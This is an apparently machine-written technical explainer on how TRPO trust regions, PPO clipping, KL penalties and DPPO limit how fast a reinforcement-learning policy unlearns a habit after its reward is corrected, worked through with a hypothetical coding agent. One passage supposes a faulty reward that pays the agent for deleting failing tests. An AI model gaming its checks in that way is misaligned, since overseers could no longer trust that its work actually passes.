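# How trust regions, clipping and KL penalties limit the speed at which a trained policy follows changed values

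## What it takes for behaviour to follow changed values

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results with a reward function. An optimiser then adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used the method on simulated robots and video games, and now use it to turn language models into assistants and coding agents. Training produces a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action, or to each next token of text, in each situation.

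When someone corrects a faulty reward, the values of actions change, but the policy keeps the same action probabilities until further training changes them. How quickly they change depends on the training algorithm, and several widely used algorithms restrict how far a policy may move. Trust regions and clipping restrict each update. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, discourages the policy from moving far from a fixed model.

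### Policy, critic and advantage

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a training loop for language models in which the policy generates responses to prompts, a reward model scores them, and the optimiser takes gradient steps based on the scores. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the standard algorithms, adds a critic, which learns to estimate how much future reward to expect from a given situation.

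The critic helps to compute the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation. The advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward when the policy also chooses the first action. The next update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

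Take a hypothetical coding agent. During training it learned to re-run the whole test suite before every edit, because this raised its success rate and the reward paid for success. Its engineers then correct the reward, and from that point the re-run only costs time. Just before an edit the agent has two options: re-run the suite first, with probability 0.99, or edit straight away, with probability 0.01. (A real agent would spread this choice over many tokens. Treating it as one two-way choice keeps the arithmetic simple.)

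Suppose a re-run reduces reward by one unit and nothing else differs. The policy nearly always re-runs, so its average reward at this point is −0.99. Editing straight away is worth 0, an advantage of +0.99. Re-running is worth −1, an advantage of only −0.01, because re-runs make up nearly all of the average.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL divergence comes in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For two options, where the old policy gives the habit probability p and the new one gives it q, the divergence from old to new is

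KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Moving the agent's probability of following the habit from 0.99 to 0.50 gives a KL divergence of 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.50), which is 0.676 − 0.039, or about 0.64 nats. The table lists this move alongside some others. Its last column gives z, the log-odds of the habit, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the habit's probability to the alternative's. The agent starts at z = ln 99, about 4.6, and reaches even odds at z = 0.

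| Habit's probability, old → new | KL from old to new (nats) | z after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.0002 | −0.04 |
| 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.0031 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.071 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.99 → 0.01 | 4.5 | −4.6 |

Changing an option's probability by one percentage point produces about sixteen times as much KL divergence at 0.99 as at 0.50. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) proves the general result that, for a fixed change in an option's probability, the KL change grows as that probability nears 0 or 1. A given KL limit therefore allows a smaller change in probability for a nearly certain habit than for a less certain one.

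The order of the two policies in the formula also matters. If they are swapped, the move from 0.99 to 0.50 measures 1.61 nats instead of 0.64. By comparison, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows a first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot that moved the policy about 0.02 nats. That figure is an average over all the situations in the data, so the policy can move more or less than that in any single situation.

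### A corrected value is not yet a corrected policy

Some learning systems store a value for each action and take the action with the highest value, so correcting a stored value can change the very next choice. PPO instead keeps value estimates in a critic and action probabilities in a policy, also called the actor. The agent acts by sampling from the policy, without using the critic. The actor and critic can even disagree permanently, as one pair did in the platform game CoinRun.

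The critic affects behaviour only during training, through the advantage. Lambert writes the basic update as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely and a number for how good that action was. Without a sampled action, there is no update. If an engineer replaced the critic with a perfect one and paused training, the agent would still re-run its tests 99 times in 100 for as long as training stayed paused.

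With training switched on, the correction affects the policy through the training loop. The current policy first collects a batch of data, which still consists almost entirely of re-runs. The algorithm then uses the corrected reward to compute advantages for that batch. The optimiser makes several passes over the batch, and the updated policy collects the next one.

PPO's critic estimates the value of a situation, not of an action, so its estimate for the moment before the edit enters the advantage of both options equally. Lambert restates the standard result that subtracting any number that depends only on the situation leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Correcting that one estimate can therefore make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change their expected direction. That direction depends on the reward the agent receives and, wherever the algorithm uses them in place of the full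 outcome, on the critic's estimates for *later* situations.

With a plain gradient step, the expected push on z away from the habit is p(1 − p) times the difference in worth between the two options. In the example, that is 0.0099 units when p is 0.99 and 0.25 at even odds, so the push starts out about 25 times weaker than it will be halfway through. The rare occasions on which the agent edits straight away provide 99% of the push. Punishing re-runs contributes almost nothing, because the re-run's own advantage is close to zero. This slowness is present even without a trust region, clip or penalty.

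PPO allows the policy and the critic to share a network. When they do, fitting the critic to a corrected reward also changes weights that the policy uses, so behaviour may shift as a side effect, though not necessarily away from the habit. Sharing has a purpose, since *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that simply training two separate networks isn't enough, because the policy network relies on gradients from the value function to learn useful features. The claim that correcting the critic changes no behaviour therefore holds strictly only when the networks are separate.

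GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average reward, without using a critic. A corrected reward changes those scores directly, but the policy is separate from them and changes only through updates on the responses it sampled.

### Revaluation and instrumental habits

Psychologists studied this gap in animals long before anyone trained a language model. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe the standard experiment in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Rats learn to press a lever for food, some over about four daily sessions and others over fifteen. The experimenters then devalue the food, for instance by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they eat it, which makes them ill. When the rats get the lever back, it no longer delivers food, so the test measures only what they had already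 learned. Moderately trained rats press much less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

Drummond and Niv explain the persistence by cached values. A learner without a model of its world stores one number per action, the total reward it expects to follow, and keeps no record of what makes up that total. When one outcome loses its value, the learner cannot subtract that part. It has to try the action again and receive less reward than it predicted. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes a version of the experiment for human participants in which only the second half of each path changes in value. A learner that relies only on cached values would keep its old preference between the two starting points, because it never passes through them while the values change.

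Here, a revaluation is a change in what actions are worth, because the reward, the environment or the critic has changed. An instrumental habit is a behaviour that the policy learned because it led to reward, and that may continue after it stops helping. This is looser than the definition in psychology, where a behaviour counts as a habit only if it has already failed to respond to devaluation.

The parallel with rats shouldn't carry much weight. The rats' test allows no new learning, while an engineer who has corrected a reward keeps training and wants to know how long the policy will take to change. The animal findings are also less uniform than textbooks suggest. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many devaluation studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. If anything, PPO's policy needs one more step than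 a rat's cached value, because the action probabilities still have to change after the value estimate is corrected.

### Three limits and where each one measures from

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which allows each update to move the policy by at most δ in average KL divergence from the policy that collected the data. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push the probability ratio, a sampled action's new probability divided by its old one, outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The KL anchor is a penalty, with coefficient β, on the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began.

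TRPO and PPO both limit the size of each step, because they measure change from the last policy. That starting point moves with every update, so many small steps can add up to a large change. The anchor penalty is always measured from the same model, so it can affect where the policy ends up as well as how fast it gets there. According to Lambert, many training runs for reasoning models now switch the anchor off entirely.

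A penalty's name or symbol may not show which model it measures distance from, so this has to be checked in each training setup. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, uses "trust-region penalty" for the penalty towards a fixed reference as well, and the PPO paper uses β for a penalty that measures distance from the previous policy.

### The same limit slows good and bad corrections

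All three limits exist because value estimates are unreliable. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues point out that when advantages are estimated, an update will typically make the policy's choices worse in some situations. They add that the objective the algorithm improves assumes the agent will keep visiting the same situations as before, which is accurate only for small steps. For language models, *LAD* (2026) states that direct gradient ascent on the reward can produce large updates and unstable training.

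Suppose a faulty score rewards the coding agent for deleting failing tests. With a step limit, one bad batch shifts the policy only a little, and the next batch has a chance to shift it back. Now suppose a correct score rewards the agent for no longer re-running the test suite. The same limit allows the same small shift, because its formula doesn't depend on whether the advantage estimate is correct. The the limit therefore protects against wrong estimates but also delays the response to right ones.

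*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the KL penalty as keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, and so where the reward model's scores deserve some trust. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) reports that removing the penalty often leads to incoherent output, but that keeping it can prevent the policy from reaching the best available policy. Whether the penalty works against a particular correction depends on how the reference model behaved. If the reference model hardly ever re-ran the test suite, the penalty pulls the trained policy away from that habit.

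The measured evidence is about stability. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Using no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, largely because of a very low score on one task. For language models, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives lower bounds on improvement and presents the trust-region constraint as a guarantee of stable learning. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* reports that GRPO collapses when the probability ratio is fixed at 1, which removes its effective trust region.

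That last work also contains a replacement limit that shows how the trade-off could become a problem. It stabilises training by leaving out samples whose probability under the current policy is extreme, since those cause the largest KL changes. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are both extreme, so depending on its thresholds, the rule could discard exactly the samples that would break the agent's habit. This is an inference from how the rule works, as the reported result concerns stability.

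None of the seven tasks in the PPO paper changes its reward partway through training, so the scores can't show how any setting affects the unlearning of a habit. The claim that these limits slow a policy's response to changed values is an interpretation, and it could be wrong for a given run. The limit may rarely bind, and the delay may instead come from the small gradient when the habitual action has a probability of 0.99, or from a critic whose estimates don't yet reflect the new reward. Few experiments have tested this directly. Such a test would apply the same reward correction to copies of one trained policy, vary only δ, ε or β, and count the updates until the habitual action's probability falls to 0.5.

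## How far a TRPO step lets behaviour move

TRPO's limit δ is measured in nats, so we can roughly estimate how many updates it takes for a habit's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the coding agent needs about ten full-sized steps. A real run could differ a good deal from this estimate, which leaves out sampling noise and everything else the policy is learning at the same time.

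### The surrogate objective and its bound

TRPO has to choose a new policy using data from the old one. It does so by maximising a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the new policy's total reward:

L(new) = J(old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) · Σ_a π_new(a|s) · A_old(s,a)

J is a policy's expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per time step. ρ_old(s) is how often the old policy visits situation s, with later visits counting for less. π_new(a|s) is the new policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, and A_old is the advantage under the old policy.

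The weak point is ρ_old. An agent that stops re-running its tests will more often edit code whose test status it doesn't know, and the old data contain few such moments. Schulman and colleagues bound the resulting error by imagining both policies acting side by side with the same random numbers. L accounts correctly for the first time the two choose different actions, but ignores later disagreements. The error therefore needs at least two disagreements, so it shrinks with the square of the disagreement rate. Their bound is

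J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · KL_max, where C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)².

KL_max is the largest KL divergence in any situation, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals J(old), so a new policy that maximises the right-hand side can't do worse than the old one.

That guarantee of improvement applies to whichever reward the advantages measure, whether faulty or corrected. It also assumes exact advantages, so it doesn't hold while the critic's estimates still reflect the old reward. The simpler of the two TRPO variants in the original paper avoids this delay because it estimates an action's value by adding up the rewards that followed, so a corrected reward counts in full from the next batch.

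The bound permits only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, which makes C about 39,600 times A_max. If the coding agent faced its choice at every time step, maximising the right-hand side would lower the habit's probability from 0.99 to about 0.98997 in one update.

For language models the original bound guarantees even less. Training usually runs without discounting, which makes C infinite, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the classical error bounds grow with the square of the response length and so guarantee nothing for long responses. They derive tighter bounds that depend on the largest divergence at any single token, and exclude from the update every response that exceeds the limit. This rule could exclude a response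 in which the habit has just changed sharply, though that is an inference.

### From the bound to a practical step

TRPO drops the penalty and maximises L while keeping the average KL divergence over the situations in the data at or below δ. It limits the average because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every situation.

One update then works as follows:

1. The current policy collects a batch, and the algorithm estimates advantages from it.
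2. The algorithm computes the gradient g of L, along with the Fisher information matrix F. For a small parameter change x, the KL divergence is about ½ · xᵀFx.
3. It solves F·s = g approximately for a direction s. This is the natural gradient, the direction that raises L most per nat of KL. A plain gradient raises L most per unit of parameter change.
4. It multiplies s by √(2δ / sᵀFs), which makes the predicted KL equal to δ.
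5. A line search checks the actual KL and the actual L on the batch, and shrinks the step until L has improved and the KL is within δ.

Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined performance. PPO later replaced steps 2 to 5 with clipping, which takes less computation.

Step 4 cancels the overall size of the advantages, so TRPO would take the same step if every advantage were ten times larger. When someone corrects a reward by making the penalty for a re-run ten times larger, unlearning therefore speeds up only to the extent that the penalty grows relative to the other things the policy is learning.

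TRPO's practical step is much larger than the bound can justify. In the repeated-choice example, the first full step at δ = 0.01 raises L by about 2 units, while the bound subtracts about 390. The evidence for this version of TRPO is experimental. Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, on simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots and on Atari games. An otherwise identical method with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with a tuned step size. They could test a limit on the maximum KL only on a simple pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower than with the limit on the average KL.

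### Counting the steps to even odds

Suppose first that the data contain only the agent's two-way choice, so the full limit of 0.01 nats applies to it. For a small change Δp in the habit's probability p, the KL divergence is about (Δp)² / (2p(1 − p)). The change that one step allows therefore depends on p, which makes probability an awkward scale for counting steps.

Measuring the probability p as 2·arcsin(√p) removes the problem, because a move of length d on this scale produces a KL divergence of about d²/2 nats wherever it starts. A full step therefore covers √(2δ), which is 0.141 for δ = 0.01. The habit starts at 2.94 and even odds lie at 1.57, so reaching even odds means moving 1.37, or about 9.7 full steps.

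The exact KL formula gives nearly the same answer. Successive full steps lower the habit's probability from 0.99 to 0.969, 0.938, 0.898, 0.850, 0.795, 0.734, 0.669, 0.600 and 0.530, and the tenth takes it below one half. The first step lowers the probability by about two percentage points, and later steps lower it by up to seven.

Seven points is close to the most any such step could change the probability. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which restates TRPO's constraint for language models, uses Pinsker's inequality, under which the squared total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence. For a single choice between two options, total variation distance is the change in either option's probability. A step of 0.01 nats can therefore change that probability by at most √0.005, or about 7.1 percentage points, so a change of 49 points takes at least seven steps.

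A habit with probability 0.9999 needs eleven steps, only one more than a habit at 0.99. The first full step lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.989, because making a very rare alternative a hundred times more likely adds little KL divergence.

These counts assume that every step uses the full 0.01 nats, which the line search may prevent. Step 4 relies on an approximation that underestimates the KL divergence of a move from near-certainty towards even odds. When the habit's probability is 0.99, the proposed step has a KL divergence of 0.017 nats, so the line search has to shrink it. At 0.9999, the proposed step would reduce the probability to below 0.01, a KL divergence of nearly 5 nats. If the line search halves the step each time it fails the check, the same calculation gives 19 steps from 0.99 and 21 from 0.9999. Shrinking the step by less each time would bring the counts closer to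 ten.

Ten updates are a small part of the robot runs in the TRPO paper, which lasted 200 updates, but they can still require a lot of simulation. Training the hopping and walking robots took a million simulated time steps per update.

### Why a plain gradient can be slower

Whether a trust region delays the response to a corrected reward depends on the update it is compared with. The earlier section gave the plain gradient's push on the log-odds as p(1 − p) times the difference in worth. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. With a softmax policy, each option's logit changes in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability. For each of the coding agent's options, one of those two factors is tiny, so neither logit moves much.

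Under this push, the policy takes time 2z + e^z − e^(−z) to reach even odds, in units where the learning rate and the difference in worth are both 1. For a near-certain habit, the e^z term dominates.

Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor of probability and show that the result corresponds to applying a natural gradient at the policy's output. The log-odds then shift by the same amount at every probability. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derive a matching formula for a version of TRPO that penalises KL divergence instead of capping it. When the policy has a separate entry for each situation, every update multiplies an option's probability by an exponential of its worth and then rescales the probabilities. They also prove that this version, which earlier work had treated as a heuristic, converges to the best policy when the weight of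 the penalty grows with each update. For simplicity, the KL penalty figures in the report's table use a fixed weight.

| Update rule | Updates from 0.99 to 0.5 | Updates from 0.9999 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient, learning rate 1 | about 110 | about 10,000 |
| Fixed KL penalty, log-odds fall by 1 per update | 5 | 10 |
| TRPO, δ = 0.01, full steps | 10 | 11 |
| TRPO, δ = 0.01, halving line search | 19 | 21 |

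The rows depend on arbitrary step sizes, so the useful comparisons are within each row. Greater certainty makes the plain gradient take about 90 times as long, but adds only one or two steps for TRPO. This advantage comes mostly from the natural gradient and the rescaling in step 4, since the limit δ only sets the length of the step. Adam, a common optimiser for PPO, also rescales gradients, so the gap is probably smaller for PPO than the table suggests.

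With three or more options, a plain gradient can strengthen the habit at first. Suppose the agent re-runs its tests with probability 0.99 (worth −1), edits straight away with probability 0.001 (worth 0), and does something worse with probability 0.009 (worth −5). The average value is −1.035, so re-running the tests has a positive advantage of 0.035. Its logit rises about 33 times as fast as the logit for editing straight away, the best option.

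Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. In their example, three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Even with exact gradients, the plain method drifts towards a suboptimal option and needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a harder case, a sequence of situations in which the best action's logit keeps falling during a long initial stage.

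These are small, idealised problems, but the same mechanism appears when values change during training. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) reports that policies naturally become stuck on a suboptimal action in tasks that change over time. When a policy gives one action a probability near 1, both the average gradient and its variance almost vanish, so noise in the reward doesn't move the policy off that action either. Hennes and colleagues also ran experiments with switched rewards, and their rule adapted faster than the plain gradient.

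### What the average hides

The ten-step figure is for a case where the habit uses the whole KL budget. In a real batch, the constraint applies to the average KL divergence across states, so the habit's share of the budget depends on what else is changing.

If the moment before an edit makes up 1% of the situations in the data and nothing else needs to change, the policy can move by a full nat there while the average KL divergence stays at 0.01. Lowering the probability of the habit from 0.99 to 0.50 takes only 0.64 nats, so the constraint would allow that change in a single update.

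If the other 99% are evenly balanced choices, each with as much at stake as the re-run, they use up nearly all the KL budget, and the habit's log-odds fall by only about 0.28 per update. At that rate, the habit's probability takes about sixteen updates to fall to one half from 0.99, and more than thirty from 0.9999. If the re-run has a tenth as much at stake as the other choices, the habit's log-odds fall a tenth as fast. As the other choices settle, they use less of the budget, and the habit's log-odds fall by more per update.

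Both calculations treat situations as independent, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so learning in other situations can strengthen or weaken the habit. TRPO also doesn't constrain the policy in situations that are missing from the batch. An engineer should therefore measure the KL divergence in the situations where the habit occurs, because an average of 0.01 is weak evidence of the divergence there.

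*A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and Wen, 2019) changes the budget δ during training. The method compares the actual gain in reward with the gain the surrogate predicted, then widens or narrows δ accordingly. After a correct change of reward, it would probably widen the region for as long as the predictions held, though the paper's experiments measure performance on standard tasks, not after such a change.

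### The alternative has to appear in the data

Everything so far assumes that the algorithm has an accurate estimate of how much better the alternative is, which it has to get by sampling. In a batch with 100 such choices, an agent at 0.99 has a 37% chance of never editing straight away. At 0.9999 the chance is 99%, and a batch would need about 10,000 choices to contain one example on average. The eleven-step figure therefore assumes much more data per step than the ten-step one.

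If the batch doesn't include the alternative, it contains no direct comparison. TRPO may still take a full-length step, because step 4 rescales even a weak gradient. The step then uses up the allowed KL divergence on changes driven by other signals in the batch, or by noise.

Removing the extra factor of probability makes this problem worse. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the rule from Hennes and colleagues has to weight each sampled action by one over its probability, while in the plain softmax gradient that weight cancels. An action with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100. The expected push on its logit is strong, but it comes in rare, large updates.

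The second TRPO variant in the original paper, called vine, offers a way around this problem. It returns to a chosen situation, tries several actions from there and compares the results. The actions don't have to be sampled from the policy, and Schulman and colleagues found that choosing them uniformly worked well on Atari. Under uniform sampling, the coding agent would edit straight away in half the trials, however strong its habit. Vine requires restoring an exact earlier state, which engineers could make possible for a coding agent by saving a snapshot of its working environment.

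### An early warning about changing rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), before PPO became standard. They used TRPO to train simulated robots on a reward model that kept changing as people compared more video clips. They changed only the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping choices random, from its standard setting. They explained that TRPO relies on the trust region for exploration, which can leave too little exploration when the reward is changing.

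A trust region slows the policy's loss of randomness but doesn't stop it, so about ten full steps in one direction can turn an even choice into a near-certain one. If the reward changes after that, the policy rarely samples the option that has become better.

Christiano and colleagues set the entropy bonus to 0.01 on every robot task except the swimmer, where they used 0.001, and scaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1. For a single choice between two options, a bonus of 0.01 makes the log-odds settle at the difference in the options' values divided by 0.01. A habit that used to be better by 0.03 settles at a probability of 0.95, which leaves the alternative well sampled. One that used to be better by 0.1 still reaches 0.99995. Their ablation experiments didn't vary the bonus, so the paper doesn't measure how much this sensible precaution helped.

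## What PPO's clipping allows and blocks

PPO replaces TRPO's limit on KL divergence with a limit on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. At the usual setting of ε = 0.2, a policy that moves exactly to its limit on every batch needs 22 batches to raise an alternative's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, but only four to lower a near-certain habit's from 0.99 to below 0.5. With just two options, these are the same change in behaviour, so the speed depends on whether the limit on raising the alternative or the limit on lowering the habit applies.

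### The clipped objective and its four cases

For each sampled action, PPO computes

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

and maximises the average over the batch. Here r is the probability ratio and A is the estimated advantage. The clip function leaves r alone inside the range and otherwise moves it to the nearer end.

Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. Suppose ε is 0.2 and r has reached 1.5. With an advantage of +1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which no longer changes with r, so the sample contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still changes with r, so the sample keeps its full gradient.

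| | Ratio above 1 + ε | Ratio below 1 − ε |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | No gradient | Full gradient, raising the probability |
| Negative advantage | Full gradient, lowering the probability | No gradient |

Between the two limits, every sample has its full gradient. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write the same rule as an on/off switch in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. A sample contributes to the gradient if A(r − 1) is zero or negative, or if r lies within ε of 1.

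In the coding agent's case, an immediate edit has a positive advantage once the reward is correct. Its samples stop contributing to the gradient when its probability exceeds 1.2 times what it was at sampling. A re-run has a negative advantage, and its samples stop contributing when its probability falls below 0.8 times what it was at sampling. If other updates have made re-runs more likely since sampling, those samples still push the probability down, however far it has risen.

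### Why the limit is not a wall

Clipping removes a gradient only once the ratio is already outside the range, so a single large step can still land far outside it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that clipping then doesn't pull the ratio back towards the range.

Samples of one action can also push another action's probability ratio past its clipping limit. If penalties on re-runs lower the probability of re-running from 0.99 to 0.792, the probability of editing straight away rises from 0.01 to 0.208, a ratio of 20.8 against a limit of 1.2. PPO permits this because the gradient came from the re-run samples, whose own ratio had only just reached its lower limit of 0.8.

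On the first gradient step after sampling, the policy hasn't changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. A training run that takes one gradient step per batch therefore never clips, whatever the value of ε, and the learning rate determines how fast the policy changes.

The exception arises in language model training, where one program, the inference engine, generates the responses and another, the training engine, computes the gradients. The two give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that the resulting ratios are most erratic for unlikely tokens. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.00010 and the training engine gives it 0.00013, the ratio starts at 1.3, and with ε = 0.2 clipping discards any reward for that token before the policy has changed. Many open-source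 implementations avoid this by recomputing the old probabilities in the training engine, so that ratios start at exactly 1. In the paper's tests, however, recomputing let the mismatch between the engines grow until training collapsed.

Li and colleagues worry about tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio above the clipping range, where nothing limits the gradient. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, which multiplies the gradient by 900. (Their own example reverses the two probabilities.) They add that dropping a token's gradient leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so clipping can't restore TRPO's guarantee of improvement.

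A milder version could hurt a useful alternative, such as editing straight away. If that behavior's probability has risen to twenty times its old value within one batch, and one of its few samples happens to go badly, PPO multiplies that sample's penalty by twenty.

### Slow upwards, fast downwards

A round here means collecting one batch and making all the updates on it. If an alternative's probability rises by the upper limit of 1.2 times each round, it takes ln 50 / ln 1.2, or about 21.5 rounds, to go from 0.01 to 0.5, and about 47 rounds from 0.0001. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 reduces these counts to about 16 and 35. If the habit's probability falls to the lower limit of 0.8 times its previous value each round, it goes from 0.99 to 0.792, 0.634, 0.507 and 0.406, dropping below 0.5 in four rounds.

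The same ε allows very different KL divergences at the two limits, even though both change a probability by the same proportion. Raising the alternative's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 produces a divergence of about 0.00018 nats, roughly a fiftieth of TRPO's usual budget of 0.01. Lowering the habit's probability from 0.99 to 0.792 produces 0.19 nats, which is about nineteen times that budget and about a thousand times the first divergence.

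These counts assume that the policy moves exactly at its limit. A real run will be slower if the learning rate is low and faster if updates overshoot. The counts also assume that the choice depends on a single token. Clipping applies to each token separately, so if editing straight away takes two unlikely tokens, each with probability 0.1, both can grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, and the count falls from 22 rounds to 11.

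The pace depends on which samples supply the gradient. With an accurate critic, the rare edits supply 99% of it, as they do with a plain policy gradient, but clipping removes their contribution once their probability passes 0.012. The re-runs still contribute, but they supply only a hundredth of the original gradient, and a few more steps at that strength change the policy little. The habit therefore falls at close to the slow pace at first. It falls faster as it weakens, because re-runs supply a tenth of the gradient when the habit's probability is 0.9 and half when it is 0.5.

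A critic that hasn't caught up with the corrected reward changes the picture. Suppose it still predicts 0 for the moment before the edit. Every re-run then has an advantage of −1, and editing straight away has an advantage of 0. Without clipping this would not change the expected push. With clipping it does, since the whole push now comes from re-runs, and those stay active until the habit has fallen to 0.792. An out-of-date critic could thus speed up unlearning for a few batches, even ones in which the agent never edits straight away. The formula implies this effect, but none of the experiments described below measures it. (GRPO has no critic, so it has no such lag.)

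Penalising the habit also doesn't control which other actions gain the probability it loses. In the earlier three-way example, the probabilities are 0.99 for re-running, 0.001 for editing straight away and 0.009 for something worse. If a batch contains only re-runs, all with negative advantages, each penalty in a plain softmax policy lowers the re-run's logit and raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. By the time the habit has fallen to 0.792, the worse option has reached about 0.203 and editing straight away only about 0.005.

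About 98% of the freed probability has gone to the wrong action. In a real agent, this runner-up may well be a close variant of the habit, such as running the same tests with a different command. The agent then has to unlearn the variant too, which can happen fairly quickly because it now samples the variant often. But only a reward for the right alternative directly raises that alternative's probability, and updates from that reward are subject to the slow limit.

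### Clip-Higher, CISPO and DPPO

Several methods loosen the limit on unlikely tokens. The simplest is Clip-Higher, part of a training recipe called DAPO. It raises the upper limit, usually to 1.28, and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The gain is modest because the permitted rise is still proportional to the token's old probability.

CISPO removes PPO's clip, so every token keeps its gradient, and caps only the weight that the probability ratio gives each token. An alternative's probability can then rise many times over within one batch, at a pace determined by the learning rate and the number of gradient steps.

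*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* criticizes PPO's reliance on the ratio r and proposes DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization). The total variation distance between two policies in a given situation equals half the average of |r − 1| over actions sampled from the old policy. PPO tests |r − 1| for only one sampled token, which gives a noisy estimate of that average. With a language model's vocabulary, this estimate can overstate or understate the change in the policy. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, although the probability rises by only about one percentage point. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of nineteen points, but the ratio is about 0.81, which PPO allows.

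DPPO keeps PPO's one-sided switch but drops a sample's gradient when the update would move the policy away from the old one and the divergence between the two policies at that token exceeds a threshold δ. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the standard version treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance is then the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracks the twenty most likely tokens performed about equally well.

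Yao and colleagues observe that the total variation version is PPO with ε replaced by δ divided by the token's old probability. With δ = 0.15, a token at 0.01 can grow to sixteen times its old probability. For a token at 0.99, the ratio of new to old probability can move about 0.15 either side of 1, a tighter range than PPO's 0.2. The two rules allow the same range when the old probability is 0.75.

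| Rule, moving at its limit | Alternative, 0.01 → 0.5 | Alternative, 0.0001 → 0.5 | Habit, 0.99 → below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 22 rounds | 47 rounds | 4 rounds |
| Clip-Higher, upper limit 1.28 | 16 | 35 | 4 |
| DPPO, total variation, δ = 0.15 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| DPPO, KL divergence, δ = 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The thresholds in the DPPO rows come from the paper's experiments. With DPPO, as with TRPO, the count barely depends on how rare the alternative is, as long as the batches contain it.

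### What the DPPO experiments found

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tested stability by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. With a stable method, the model should eventually solve all of them in training. It came close with DPPO, but training collapsed with CISPO and with an otherwise unrestricted policy gradient, despite a very low learning rate.

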